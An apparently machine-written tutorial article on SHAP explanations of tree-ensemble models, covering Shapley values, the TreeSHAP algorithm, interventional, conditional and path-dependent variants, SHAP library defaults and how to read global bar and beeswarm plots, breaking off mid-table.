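# Global SHAP explanations of tree-ensemble models: what they show about reliance on inputs, and how the picture changes when a group of inputs is removed

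## Tree ensembles, Shapley values and three meanings of "the model relies on this input"

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a machine-learning model's prediction among the model's inputs. If a model puts a patient's risk at 80 and the average patient's at 20, SHAP splits the 60-point difference into shares for inputs such as fever and cough. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017, adapting a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Averaging the size of each input's shares over many patients gives a ranking of the inputs, and analysts often treat the top-ranked inputs as the ones the model relies on.

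They do this most often with models built from decision trees, which *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) counts among the most popular models in practice. Nobody can check such a model by reading it. The model that Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) fitted in *Explainable AI for Trees* to predict mortality from a US health survey had 6,765 trees. Readers therefore need a summary, and the conclusions a SHAP summary can support depend on how trees make predictions and on what "relies" means.

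### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then-else rules. To make a prediction for a row of data, the program compares one feature (one input column) with a threshold, follows the matching branch to the next comparison, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds a single number, which in a tree that predicts a quantity is typically the mean outcome of the training rows that ended up there.

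The training algorithm chooses the comparisons one at a time, each time trying the available features and thresholds and keeping the split that leaves the two resulting groups most uniform. This makes single trees unstable. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. If two features carry nearly the same information, a few rows may determine which one is used for the split.

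A random forest reduces this by averaging many trees. Each tree is grown on a random sample of the training rows, drawn with replacement so that some rows repeat and others are left out, and each split can be restricted to a random subset of the features. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the trees then make partly different errors, some of which cancel in the average.

Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Suppose a patient's true score is 80 and the model starts from the overall mean of 20, so the error is 60. If the first tree puts this patient in a leaf with others who have the same error, the leaf holds 60, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of it, say a tenth. The prediction moves to 26. The next tree is fitted to the remaining error of 54, which moves the prediction to 31.4, and the process repeats for hundreds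 or thousands of rounds.

Random forests and boosted trees are trained differently, but the finished models have the same form. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the popular boosting package XGBoost, points out that both are collections of trees whose leaf values are added together. A random forest averages those values, but an average is just a sum divided by the number of trees. The term "tree ensemble" covers both.

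Boosted classifiers for yes/no outcomes add up log-odds rather than probabilities, which confuses many readers of SHAP plots. They do this because a sum of leaf values can be any number, such as −3 or 7, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below. The program converts the total $F$ into a probability only at the end, with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-F})$.

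The same step in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point. A contribution of +1 raises a patient's probability from 50% to 73% if the total log-odds were 0, but only from 95% to 98% if they were 3. According to its documentation, the SHAP software explains the raw output of a yes/no XGBoost model, which is in log-odds, and offers probability as a separate option. Scikit-learn's random forests average probabilities directly, so their contributions are in probability points. Bars from a forest and a boosted classifier can therefore have different units even if they look alike.

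### Three questions inside one word

Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) observe in *qshap* that the common importance measures for tree ensembles "answer different questions". Similarly, "the model relies on this input" can be a claim about the model's output, its accuracy, or every good model of the same data.

A model relies on an input in the output sense if changing that input, with the fitted model held fixed, changes the predictions. The accuracy of the predictions doesn't matter, so a model that has memorised noise in the ward number relies on ward number in this sense. Ordinary SHAP values measure only this kind of reliance.

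A model can also rely on an input for its accuracy. To measure this, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, scramble one input across rows, so that it keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the outcome. They then divide the model's error after scrambling by its error before. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that it doesn't change. The ratio can even fall below 1, for instance when a model's predictions rise with an input that is actually associated with lower outcomes. Such a model responds to the input but would be more accurate with the scrambled values. Confusingly, they call this ratio "model reliance", though it measures a change in error, not in output.

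Shapley's rule can also divide a model's accuracy among its inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply it to the reduction in a model's error, and Jiang and colleagues apply it to $R^2$, the fraction of the outcome's variation that a model explains. The usual SHAP ranking instead averages shares of predictions, and these averages do not add up to any measure of fit.

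Another meaning is that accurate prediction requires the input. Suppose a dataset has columns for ear temperature and forehead temperature that are identical in every row, and a tree splits only on ear temperature. Its output changes with ear temperature, and shuffling that column lowers its accuracy. But a new tree trained without that column will split on forehead temperature and predict just as well. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require ear temperature, even though the first tree depends on it completely. Covert and colleagues point out that removing two perfectly correlated features one at a time makes both seem unimportant, however much they matter together.

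Deleting an input and retraining thus compares two models and, as Fisher and colleagues stress, does not measure how much either model depends on the input. To find out whether an input is needed, they instead consider all the models of a given type that predict almost as well as a chosen benchmark, which they call a Rashomon set, and report the lowest and highest accuracy-based reliance in that set. If the lowest value is large, every good model of that type must use the input, and if the highest is small, an analyst can drop the input with little loss of accuracy.

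Both patterns occur in practice, as do many cases in between. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) enumerates every near-optimal small tree for several datasets. In one dataset, the same two features matter most in all the good trees. The finding is weaker for data on criminal reoffending, where features that record prior offences are very important in some of the good trees. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) notes that other researchers have worked out the corresponding range for random forests.

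A SHAP ranking is therefore evidence about one fitted function. The claim that we cannot predict without the top-ranked feature concerns all competing functions too, so it needs further evidence.

### The Shapley value

Shapley asked how to divide a team's winnings among its members when each member's usefulness depends on who else is on the team. His solution adds the members one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the team's winnings, and averages that credit over every possible order of joining.

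In SHAP the players are features, and the winnings are the model's prediction for one row. A feature "arrives" when its value becomes known. Write $f_x(S)$ for the expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known for row $x$. With nothing known, this is the average prediction, or base value. With everything known, it is the actual prediction. For a model with $M$ features forming the set $N$, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

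$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, since the features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two features that could come before it when it is second. The weights sum to 1, and each position in the order gets the same total weight.

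Four properties matter for everything that people do with these values:

- The SHAP values of a row sum to its prediction minus the base value.
- A feature that never changes $f_x(S)$, whatever set it joins, gets zero.
- For a sum of trees, a feature's SHAP value is the sum of its SHAP values in the single trees.
- If a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, the feature's SHAP value does not fall.

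A column that appears in no tree may not meet the condition for a zero SHAP value. This depends on how the software fills in the values of unknown features, which is the delicate part of calculating SHAP values for trees.

### A patient with fever and a cough

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate the rule with a small tree that has two yes/no features, Fever and Cough. It predicts a risk score of 80 for patients who have both and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations are equally common, so the base value is 80/4 = 20.

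Take a patient with both symptoms. If only the fever is known, half of the patients like this one also have a cough, and the expected prediction is 40. If only the cough is known, it is again 40. With both known, it is 80. There are two orders of arrival:

| Order | Expected prediction | Credit to Fever | Credit to Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then Cough | 20 → 40 → 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Cough, then Fever | 20 → 40 → 80 | 40 | 20 |
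| Average | | 30 | 30 |

Each feature gets 30 of the 60 points, and 20 + 30 + 30 equals the prediction of 80. The symptom added second always looks more important because it completes the pair. Averaging over both orders removes this effect.

An older shortcut for trees, the Saabas method, follows the tree's own sequence of splits and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. This tree splits on Fever first, so Fever gets 20 and Cough 40. If we add 10 points to the prediction for anyone with a cough, Cough matters more, and the training algorithm splits on it first. The base value is now 25 and our patient's prediction is 90. The shortcut gives Cough 25 and Fever 40, so Cough's credit has fallen even though its effect has grown. Shapley's averaging correctly raises Cough's credit from 30 to 35 and leaves Fever's at 30.

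Lundberg and colleagues showed the original tree to 34 people recruited online, described it as a model of disease risk, and asked them to divide the 60 points between Fever and Cough as they saw best. The even 30–30 split was the most popular answer. Fewer people gave more to Fever, and fewer still gave more to Cough. This is modest support from one symmetrical case, but it shows that the rule can agree with ordinary intuitions about credit.

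The calculation did not use the patients' actual outcomes, so the SHAP values would still be 30 and 30 even if the tree's predictions were wrong and neither symptom had anything to do with the disease.

### Why people check models this way

Much of the demand for these explanations comes from a worry that a model scores well for bad reasons. *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods* (2026) compares the wavelengths with the highest SHAP values to those human classifiers traditionally use, to check that spurious correlations were not driving its tree ensembles' classifications of hot stars. *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026) reports the mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of a feature's SHAP values, as the model's "overall reliance" on that feature. It also warns that the values describe the fitted model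 and not what causes cement to perform well.

One bad reason is leakage, where an input contains the answer. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia on admission, and one of its columns records whether the patient received antibiotics, which staff filled in after the diagnosis. The model will do very well in testing but fail on new patients, for whom that column is still empty. Accuracy on past data can't reveal the problem, but a SHAP plot that ranks antibiotics far above every symptom will reveal it to anyone who knows how the hospital keeps its records.

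The other worry is that the model relies on an input it ought not to use, or on a proxy for it, meaning a feature that carries much of the same information. Removing a column for race does little if the model can use postcode in its place. Fisher and colleagues studied this problem in COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they studied a broad class of models that predict its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

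## How SHAP values are calculated for a tree ensemble

The Shapley formula needs $f_x(S)$, the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, for every possible set $S$. Each split in a tree compares a feature's value with a threshold and has no branch for unknown values, so calculating SHAP values requires choosing what to use in place of the missing ones. Different choices can give different SHAP values for the same model and patient.

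### Evaluating a tree with missing values

Lundberg and colleagues use information that the tree already stores, namely how many training rows reached each node. With these counts the program can evaluate a tree for any set of known features:

1. Start at the root.
2. If the split uses a known feature, follow the branch that fits the patient's value.
3. If the split uses an unknown feature, go down both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by the share of the node's training rows that took it.
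4. At a leaf, return the leaf's value.

The Fever and Cough tree from the previous section has 25 training patients for each combination of symptoms. Suppose a new patient has both symptoms, but only the cough is known. The root splits on Fever, which is unknown, so the calculation follows both branches and weights each by 1/2, its share of the training patients. On the fever side, the known cough leads to the leaf with value 80. Every leaf on the other side has value 0, so the expected prediction is 40.

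This calculation includes branches that the patient would never take, so an input can get a nonzero SHAP value even when changing it would not change the patient's score. For example, a patient with a cough but no fever scores 0, and would also score 0 without the cough. If whether the patient has a fever is still unknown, learning of the cough raises the expected prediction from the base value of 20 to 40. If the absence of fever is already known, learning of the cough changes nothing. Cough's SHAP value is the average of +20 and 0, which is +10.

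Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, also prove that features the model ignores for a given row can still get credit. Their example is a model that uses one pair of features when a fifth feature is negative and another pair when it is positive. They conclude that SHAP values are not truly local explanations, even though each one is calculated for a single row.

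### Counting subsets by size

One run of the procedure visits each leaf at most once. With $T$ trees, at most $L$ leaves per tree and $M$ features, there are $2^M$ sets of known features, so the direct calculation takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $TL2^M$, written $O(TL2^M)$. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) give $O(TLM2^M)$, with an extra factor of $M$ because each feature needs a separate sum. Their mortality data had 79 features, which makes about $6\times10^{23}$ sets for each of the model's 6,765 trees.

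Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, avoids this by working leaf by leaf. A leaf adds its own value to the expected prediction, multiplied by the share of the weight that reaches it. That share is a product with one factor for each feature on the path, a form that *QuadraSHAP* (2026) spells out:

$$f_x(S)=\sum_{\ell} v_\ell \prod_{j\in P_\ell\cap S} o_{j\ell}\prod_{j\in P_\ell\setminus S} z_{j\ell}$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the value of leaf $\ell$ and $P_\ell$ is the set of features on the path to it. For a known feature $j$, the factor $o_{j\ell}$ is 1 if the patient's value follows the path at every split on $j$, and 0 otherwise. For an unknown feature $j$, the factor $z_{j\ell}$ is the product of the training shares at those splits.

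Features that are not on the path never change the leaf's contribution. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives a short proof that removing such features does not affect the Shapley values of the others. The calculation for the leaf therefore needs only the features on its path, which are at most $D$ of the 79, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree.

A path of 10 features still has 1,024 subsets. But the Shapley weight of a subset depends only on its size, so the algorithm can pool all subsets of the same size. Suppose a leaf with the value 80 lies below four splits, on Fever, Cough, Chills and Fatigue. Each split divides the training rows in half, every other leaf holds 0, and the patient has all four symptoms. To find Fever's credit, look at the other three features. Each has the factor 1 if known and 1/2 if unknown, and multiplying out one bracket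 per feature gives

$$\left(\tfrac12+y\right)^3=\tfrac18+\tfrac34\,y+\tfrac32\,y^2+y^3$$

The coefficient of $y^k$ is the total for all subsets with $k$ known features, so four numbers replace the eight subsets. With four features, the Shapley weights for sizes 0 to 3 are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, and the weighted total is 15/32. Fever's own factor rises from 1/2 to 1 when it becomes known, so its credit is $80\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac{15}{32}=18.75$. The other three symptoms get the same credit, and the four credits plus the base value of 5 add up to 80.

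TreeSHAP keeps such a list of totals as it moves down the tree and extends it whenever it meets a new feature. At each leaf, it leaves out each feature in turn, as with Fever in the example, by undoing that feature's update instead of rebuilding the list. When a path splits twice on the same feature, it also undoes the earlier update so that the feature counts as one player. Each update takes at most $D$ operations and a leaf needs up to $D$ updates, so the total is up to $D^2$ operations per leaf and $O(TLD^2)$ for the whole ensemble.

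In Lundberg and colleagues' tests, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. They also checked it against the direct calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. Unlike TreeSHAP, methods that treat the model as a black box must sample the subsets, so their results vary from run to run. For a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would need almost two days of processor time to reduce that variation to a low level.

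### Why gain, split counts and path order mislead

Before SHAP, analysts mostly ranked features by how the tree used them during training. They counted the splits on each feature (split count) or added up the reduction in training error from those splits (gain). The Saabas method from the previous section applies the same idea to a single prediction, giving credit to features in the order they appear along the path.

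Lundberg and colleagues test these measures on the two trees from the previous section, the original and the one that adds 10 points for a cough and has Cough at the root. The table compares the two trees, assuming 25 patients in each group and outcomes equal to the predictions. Each tree has three splits, one at the root and one on each side below it.

| Measure | Original: Fever | Original: Cough | With 10 extra points: Fever | With 10 extra points: Cough |
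|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain (fall in mean squared error) | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Path-order credit, patient with both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP value, patient with both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, all patients | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

A feature's gain is the total drop in mean squared error from its splits. In the original tree, the split on Fever lowers the error from 1,200 to 800, and the splits on Cough lower it to 0. In the changed tree, the split on Cough lowers the error from 1,425 to 800, and the splits on Fever lower it to 0. Cough's gain therefore drops from 800 to 625, even though its effect is larger in the changed tree. Its split count and path-order credit also drop. Lundberg and colleagues call a measure inconsistent if it can fall when a feature's effect grows. Of the global measures they compare,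 only the mean absolute SHAP value and the increase in error after shuffling a feature rank Cough above Fever in the changed model.

Each of these older measures considers the features in only one order, the order in which the tree splits on them. In the tree with four symptoms, the expected prediction along the path rises from 5 to 10, 20, 40 and 80. Path order therefore credits the symptoms with 5, 10, 20 and 40 points, but all four play the same part in the model and SHAP gives each of them 18.75. The feature at the root gets the least credit, even though, as Lundberg and colleagues point out, it is probably the most important one, since the training algorithm chose it first.

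Averaging over many trees helps somewhat. For yes/no features, the Saabas values provably equal the SHAP values in an infinite ensemble of fully grown random trees, because every order of the features then occurs equally often. Real ensembles are finite and their training algorithms choose useful splits, so the two need not be equal. The SHAP library still offers the Saabas method as a faster option, `approximate=True`, which according to its documentation puts too much weight on the lower splits.

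### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

So far the two symptoms have been independent, meaning fever was as common among coughing patients as among the rest. In real data, features are usually correlated, and the SHAP values then depend on how the program fills in the unknown features. There are three common ways to do this.

Interventional SHAP fills them in from background data and ignores what the known features imply:

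$$f_x(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\approx\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}f\bigl(x_S,z^{(r)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the patient's values of the known features, $\bar S$ for the set of unknown features, $X_{\bar S}$ for the values of those unknown features in a random member of the population, and $z^{(r)}$ for the $r$-th of $R$ background rows.

Conditional SHAP averages only over people who share the patient's known values:

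$$f_x(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Path-dependent SHAP uses the branch counts, as in the procedure and the leaf formula above.

Now suppose that the symptoms tend to occur together. Of 100 patients, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. The model still predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so its base value is now 32. For a patient with both symptoms, when only the cough is known, the interventional expectation is 40 because half of all patients have a fever. The conditional expectation is 64 because 40 of the 50 patients with a cough also have a fever.

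The path-dependent answer varies with the layout of the tree, even between two trees that give identical predictions for every patient. If Fever is at the root, the program reaches that split before it can use the known cough, so it sends half of the weight down each branch and gets 40. If Cough is at the root, the program first follows the branch for coughing patients, 80% of whom have a fever, and gets 64.

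| Version | Only Fever known | Only Cough known | SHAP value of Fever | SHAP value of Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |
| Path-dependent, Fever at the root | 64 | 40 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, Cough at the root | 40 | 64 | 12 | 36 |

Laberge and Pequignot explain how TreeSHAP calculates the interventional values. It compares the patient with one background row at a time. At each split, it follows a single branch if both would take it, and otherwise explores both branches and records which feature caused the difference. Once a path has used either the patient's or the background row's value for a feature, it must keep using that value at later splits on the feature. At the leaf, a short formula gives each feature's contribution.

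In the example, comparing our patient with a background patient who has neither symptom gives Fever and Cough 40 points each. If the background patient has only a cough, Fever gets all 80 points, and if they have only a fever, Cough gets all 80. A background patient with both symptoms has the same score as ours, so both inputs get 0. Of the 100 background patients, 40 have neither symptom and 10 have only a cough, so Fever's average is $(40\times40+10\times80)/100=24$.

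An interventional SHAP value therefore averages the answers to questions of the form "why does this patient score higher than that one?", and it depends on whom the analyst puts in the background data. Computing these values takes $O(TRL)$ time, which is proportional to the number of background rows, $R$.

### The same predictions, different rankings

The last two rows of the table are a small version of a result in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023), which constructs two trees with two features that compute exactly the same function. For at least 27% of the rows, path-dependent SHAP ranks a different feature first for each tree. The two root splits reduce the training error by almost the same amount, so training could easily have produced either tree. Interventional and conditional values don't have this problem, because they depend only on the model's predictions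 and not on how the tree arrives at them.

More training data doesn't correct the path-dependent values. In the example with 100 patients, the branch shares were already exact, but the values still came out as 36 and 12 because the program mixed the two kinds of expectation, treating one symptom conditionally and the other interventionally.

Both examples use a single tree, and the effect is weaker in an ensemble. If half of the trees have Fever at the root and half have Cough, each symptom again averages 24. But tree-growing algorithms favour the feature that reduces the error most, so a slightly more informative symptom can be at the root of most trees and receive most of the extra credit.

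Amoukou and colleagues measured the error in path-dependent SHAP values using simulated data. They trained a random forest on 10,000 rows with five features, each pair correlated at 0.7, and calculated the true conditional SHAP values from the known distribution of the data. They then expressed each feature's error as a fraction of its true SHAP value and added up the five fractions. The average total was 3.31 for path-dependent TreeSHAP, or about 66% per feature, and 0.90 for their own estimator, or about 18% per feature. For each leaf, their estimator finds the training rows that meet the leaf's conditions on the known features and calculates what share of them meets the remaining conditions, instead of relying on the branch counts along the path.

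TreeSHAP did well when features were independent but fell behind the new estimator as the correlation grew. The gap was smaller for rankings. On average, TreeSHAP recovered 86% of the features with the highest and lowest values, compared with 94% for the new estimator.

These errors are distances from the conditional values, so the experiment shows that path-dependent SHAP estimates those values badly. It doesn't show that they are the right target. The data were simulated, and dividing by true values close to zero can inflate the errors. The more accurate estimator took 64 seconds for 1,000 rows of a census dataset, while TreeSHAP took 3.

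When the background data are the training data, path-dependent and interventional SHAP values can differ only if some tree has a path that splits on at least two features. If every tree has only one split, the two agree however correlated the features are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the difference as widely recognised, but its statement that the difference appears "whenever features are correlated" is slightly too strong.

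### True to the model or true to the data

Path-dependent SHAP is best seen as a fast approximation. The main dispute is between the interventional and conditional versions, which differ most clearly in how they treat a feature that the model ignores.

Suppose a tree splits only on Fever and predicts 80 with a fever and 0 without. For the same 100 patients as before, the base value is 40. For a patient with both symptoms, interventional SHAP gives Fever all 40 points and Cough none. Conditional SHAP gives Fever 28 and Cough 12, even though the tree does not use Cough, because knowing about the cough makes a fever, and so a high score, more likely.

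This seems a decisive objection to conditional values for someone who wants to know what the model relies on. The model computes its output only from the columns, and we can change one column while leaving the others alone. In this sense the columns cause the output, even if they don't cause the disease. The SHAP documentation bases the interventional option on "the rules dictated by causal inference" and cites *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019).

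Supporters of conditional values reply, with good reason, that interventional SHAP runs the model on unrealistic patients. In the dataset where ear and forehead temperature are identical in every row, the program calculates an interventional value by combining this patient's ear temperature of 39.5 °C with a background patient's forehead temperature of 36.8 °C. No training row has such a combination. If the model splits on both columns, its prediction for that combination depends on where the splits happened to fall and was never checked against an outcome. Part of the credit then reflects how the model behaves on inputs for which nobody will use it.

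*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another objection, that in the real world a change in one feature may change another. Its method uses known causal relations among the features, so that a feature can also get credit for its effects through other features. This requires causal knowledge that many analysts don't have.

Lundberg and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they benchmarked explanation methods. One way they hid features from a model was to fill in plausible values given the remaining features. They note that this avoids unrealistic rows but favors methods that give importance to features that are merely correlated with the ones that matter.

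*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two applications with real data to argue that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP values are right in general, and that the choice depends on the analyst's question. A bank that wants to know which entries on an application form its model responds to should use interventional values. A researcher who wants to know which measurements carry the information behind a prediction has a reason to prefer conditional values, though they are harder to estimate.

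I think that settles most of the matter for the kind of reliance that SHAP plots are supposed to reveal.

Interventional SHAP values directly describe how the fitted model uses its inputs, but when features are highly correlated, some of the calculation involves evaluating the model on combinations of feature values outside the data.

### What the SHAP library does by default

In the Python library, the class `TreeExplainer` calculates SHAP values for trees. Its setting for unknown features defaults to `"auto"`, which, according to the SHAP documentation, uses interventional SHAP if the user supplies background data and path-dependent SHAP if not. So `TreeExplainer(model)` and `TreeExplainer(model, data)` run different methods, and an analyst can switch between them without intending to.

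If a methods section mentions only "TreeSHAP", readers can't tell which version of it produced the plot, even from the date. The default setting was called `"interventional"` before version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list as released in March 2025.

The library checks that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's output, but this check can't show which version ran, because all four rows of the table above add up to 80.

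The documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen rows as background data. More rows make the averages more precise and the calculation proportionally slower. The library may use only a sample of a large table, and since version 0.52.0 (May 2026) it logs a message when it does.

By default, the library explains the raw output of the trees, which is log-odds for boosted yes/no classifiers and probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. For classifiers from the boosting packages XGBoost and LightGBM, it returns one SHAP value per row and feature. For a random forest, it returns a separate set of values for each of the two classes. The values in the two sets are equal in size and opposite in sign because the two probabilities add up to 1, so an analyst who plots the wrong class sees every effect reversed.

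A user can get SHAP values on the probability scale for a boosted classifier, but only with the interventional version. The sigmoid function is nonlinear, and Lundberg and colleagues found no simple way to convert the SHAP values exactly. Instead, the program compares the patient with one background row at a time and rescales the contributions. If the patient's log-odds are 3 and the background patient's are 0, their probabilities are 95% and 50%. The log-odds difference of 3 becomes a difference of 45 percentage points, so a contribution of +1 becomes about 15 percentage points. The rescaled contributions add up correctly on the probability scale, but they only approximate the Shapley values of the probability.

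### Interactions and very deep trees

A SHAP value combines a feature's own effect with its share of the effects that arise only in combination with other features. Lundberg and colleagues extended TreeSHAP to separate the two for each pair of features. In the original example with independent symptoms, the patient's 60 points split into 20 for Fever alone, 20 for Cough alone and 20 for the combination. Dividing the last 20 equally gives the ordinary SHAP values of 30 for each symptom. Separating the effects takes $M$ times as long as computing ordinary SHAP values, because the program repeats its work for each of the $M$ features.

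*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) makes such calculations practical for larger models by replacing the list of subset sizes with an average over a probability $p$. Each of the other features is known with probability $p$, and the algorithm averages the effect of the feature being explained over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. In the example with four symptoms, the other three features contribute the average of $(\tfrac12+\tfrac12p)^3$, which is again 15/32. Eight well-chosen values of $p$ are enough to match the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

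On 12 XGBoost models, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and up to 58 times as fast for interactions between pairs of features. It also stays accurate in trees deeper than 32 levels, where TreeSHAP's rounding errors grow out of control. The new method makes it practical to compute interactions among three or more features. For combinations of six features, it was about 1,200 times as fast as its predecessor on a model of forest cover types.

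The authors merged their processor code into XGBoost for the release after version 3.2.0, and the SHAP library calls XGBoost's code to calculate path-dependent values for XGBoost models. The values are still path-dependent, so two trees with identical predictions can give different rankings of the inputs.

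## How global SHAP plots are built and how to read a dominant feature

Running TreeSHAP on a whole dataset produces a table of SHAP values with one row per patient and one column per feature. The bar chart reduces each column of this table to a single number, and the beeswarm plot draws every entry as a dot.

### From the table to the bars

The whole table for the two Fever and Cough models fits on a page because there are only four kinds of patient. The base value is 20 for the original tree and 25 for the changed one, which adds 10 points for a cough.

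| Patient | Original: prediction | Fever | Cough | With 10 extra points: prediction | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 80 | +30 | +30 | 90 | +30 | +35 |
| Fever only | 0 | +10 | −30 | 0 | +10 | −35 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30 | +10 | 10 | −30 | +15 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −15 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | | **20** | **20** | | **20** | **25** |

The base value plus the values in each row equals the prediction, so the changed model predicts 25 − 30 + 15 = 10 for a patient with only a cough.

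The plain average of any column is zero here, since the credits above the base value offset those below it. The software therefore drops the signs before averaging. For $n$ rows, the mean absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$I_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the feature's SHAP value in row $i$. For Cough in the changed model this is (35 + 35 + 15 + 15)/4 = 25. The bar chart shows these averages, usually with the longest bar at the top.

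A bar has the same unit as the model's output, so Cough moves the risk score by 25 points on average, up or down. The bar's length also depends on which rows the analyst explains. If a hospital explained only patients with both symptoms, the same changed model would have bars of 30 and 35.

### What the average hides

The length of a bar depends on both how large a feature's effect is and how many people have it. Suppose a model adds 50 points to the score of the 10 patients in 1,000 who have a very abnormal blood test, and 2 points to the score of the 500 who have a cough, and that the two are unrelated. The blood test gets a SHAP value of +49.5 for the 10 patients and −0.5 for the other 990, so its mean absolute value is 0.99. Cough gets +1 or −1 for everyone, so its mean absolute value is 1. The two bars are almost equal, even though the blood test adds 50 points for a few patients and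 cough adds only 2 points for half of them.

A yes/no feature that adds $a$ points for a share $p$ of the patients has a bar of length $2ap(1-p)$. The bar is longest when half of the patients have the feature and shrinks towards zero as the feature becomes rare, so a feature with a short bar can still be decisive for some patients.

The bar also has no direction. Fever's bar of 20 would be just as long if fever lowered the risk score.

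The bar chart also hides interactions. In a model that adds 40 points for each symptom, patients with one symptom score 40 and patients with both score 80. Every SHAP value is +20 or −20, so both bars are 20. The original tree has the same bar chart, even though in that tree a cough changes nothing for a patient without a fever.

### What colour and spread recover

Lundberg and colleagues introduced the beeswarm plot, which they call a SHAP summary plot, to show what the bars leave out. The software sorts the features by the same global score and gives each one a horizontal line. On each line it places one dot per person at that person's SHAP value, stacking dots vertically where they would overlap. It colours each dot by the person's value of the feature, from blue for low to red for high.

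In the blood test example, the plot would show a difference that the bars didn't show. The blood test would have a thick pile of blue dots just left of zero and 10 red dots far to the right at +49.5, while cough would have two piles, at −1 and +1.

The beeswarm also distinguishes the two models whose bars are both 20. In the model where each symptom adds 40 points, the red dots on Cough's line are all at +20 and the blue dots are all at −20. In the original tree, the red dots are at +10 and +30, because a cough raises the prediction more when the patient also has a fever. Spread among dots of the same colour is a sign that the feature's effect depends on other features.

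Spread in SHAP values is not conclusive evidence of an interaction. Path-dependent and conditional values can spread out when features are correlated, even if the model only adds up separate effects. In such a model, the conditional value of Cough depends on whether the patient has a fever, because fever makes a cough more likely. Interventional values do not spread in this way for such a model.

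Lundberg and colleagues drew the plot for a model that predicts deaths among 9,932 people from a US health survey, with up to 20 years of follow-up. Age is at the top, and the colour changes smoothly from blue to red as the risk rises. Systolic blood pressure has a large effect only for a minority of people with high readings. For their later model of the same survey, they point out that the rare large effects always stretch to the right, towards higher risk. An extreme medical measurement can greatly raise a person's predicted risk, but hardly any measurement can lower it by as much.

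Readers need to know how a column is coded to interpret its colours. In the later plot, the blue dots on the line for sex are men, because the dataset uses the lower number for men, and they lie on the side of higher risk. Colours can also appear out of order along a line. If very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, the blue and red dots will both lie on the right, with the purple ones in between on the left.

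Analysts use a dependence plot to find the other feature behind an interaction, which the beeswarm does not show. The plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Many people in the survey had a systolic pressure of 180, and their dots form a vertical strip. When Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age, they found that the same reading raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

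### Other ways to give a feature one score

The mean absolute SHAP value is one of several global scores, and they can rank the same features differently. The table shows five of these scores for the Fever and Cough models, assuming that the patients' outcomes equal the predictions. Each pair of numbers lists Fever first.

| Score | What it measures | Original | With 10 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
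| Mean absolute SHAP value | How far the feature moves predictions on average | 20, 20 | 20, 25 |
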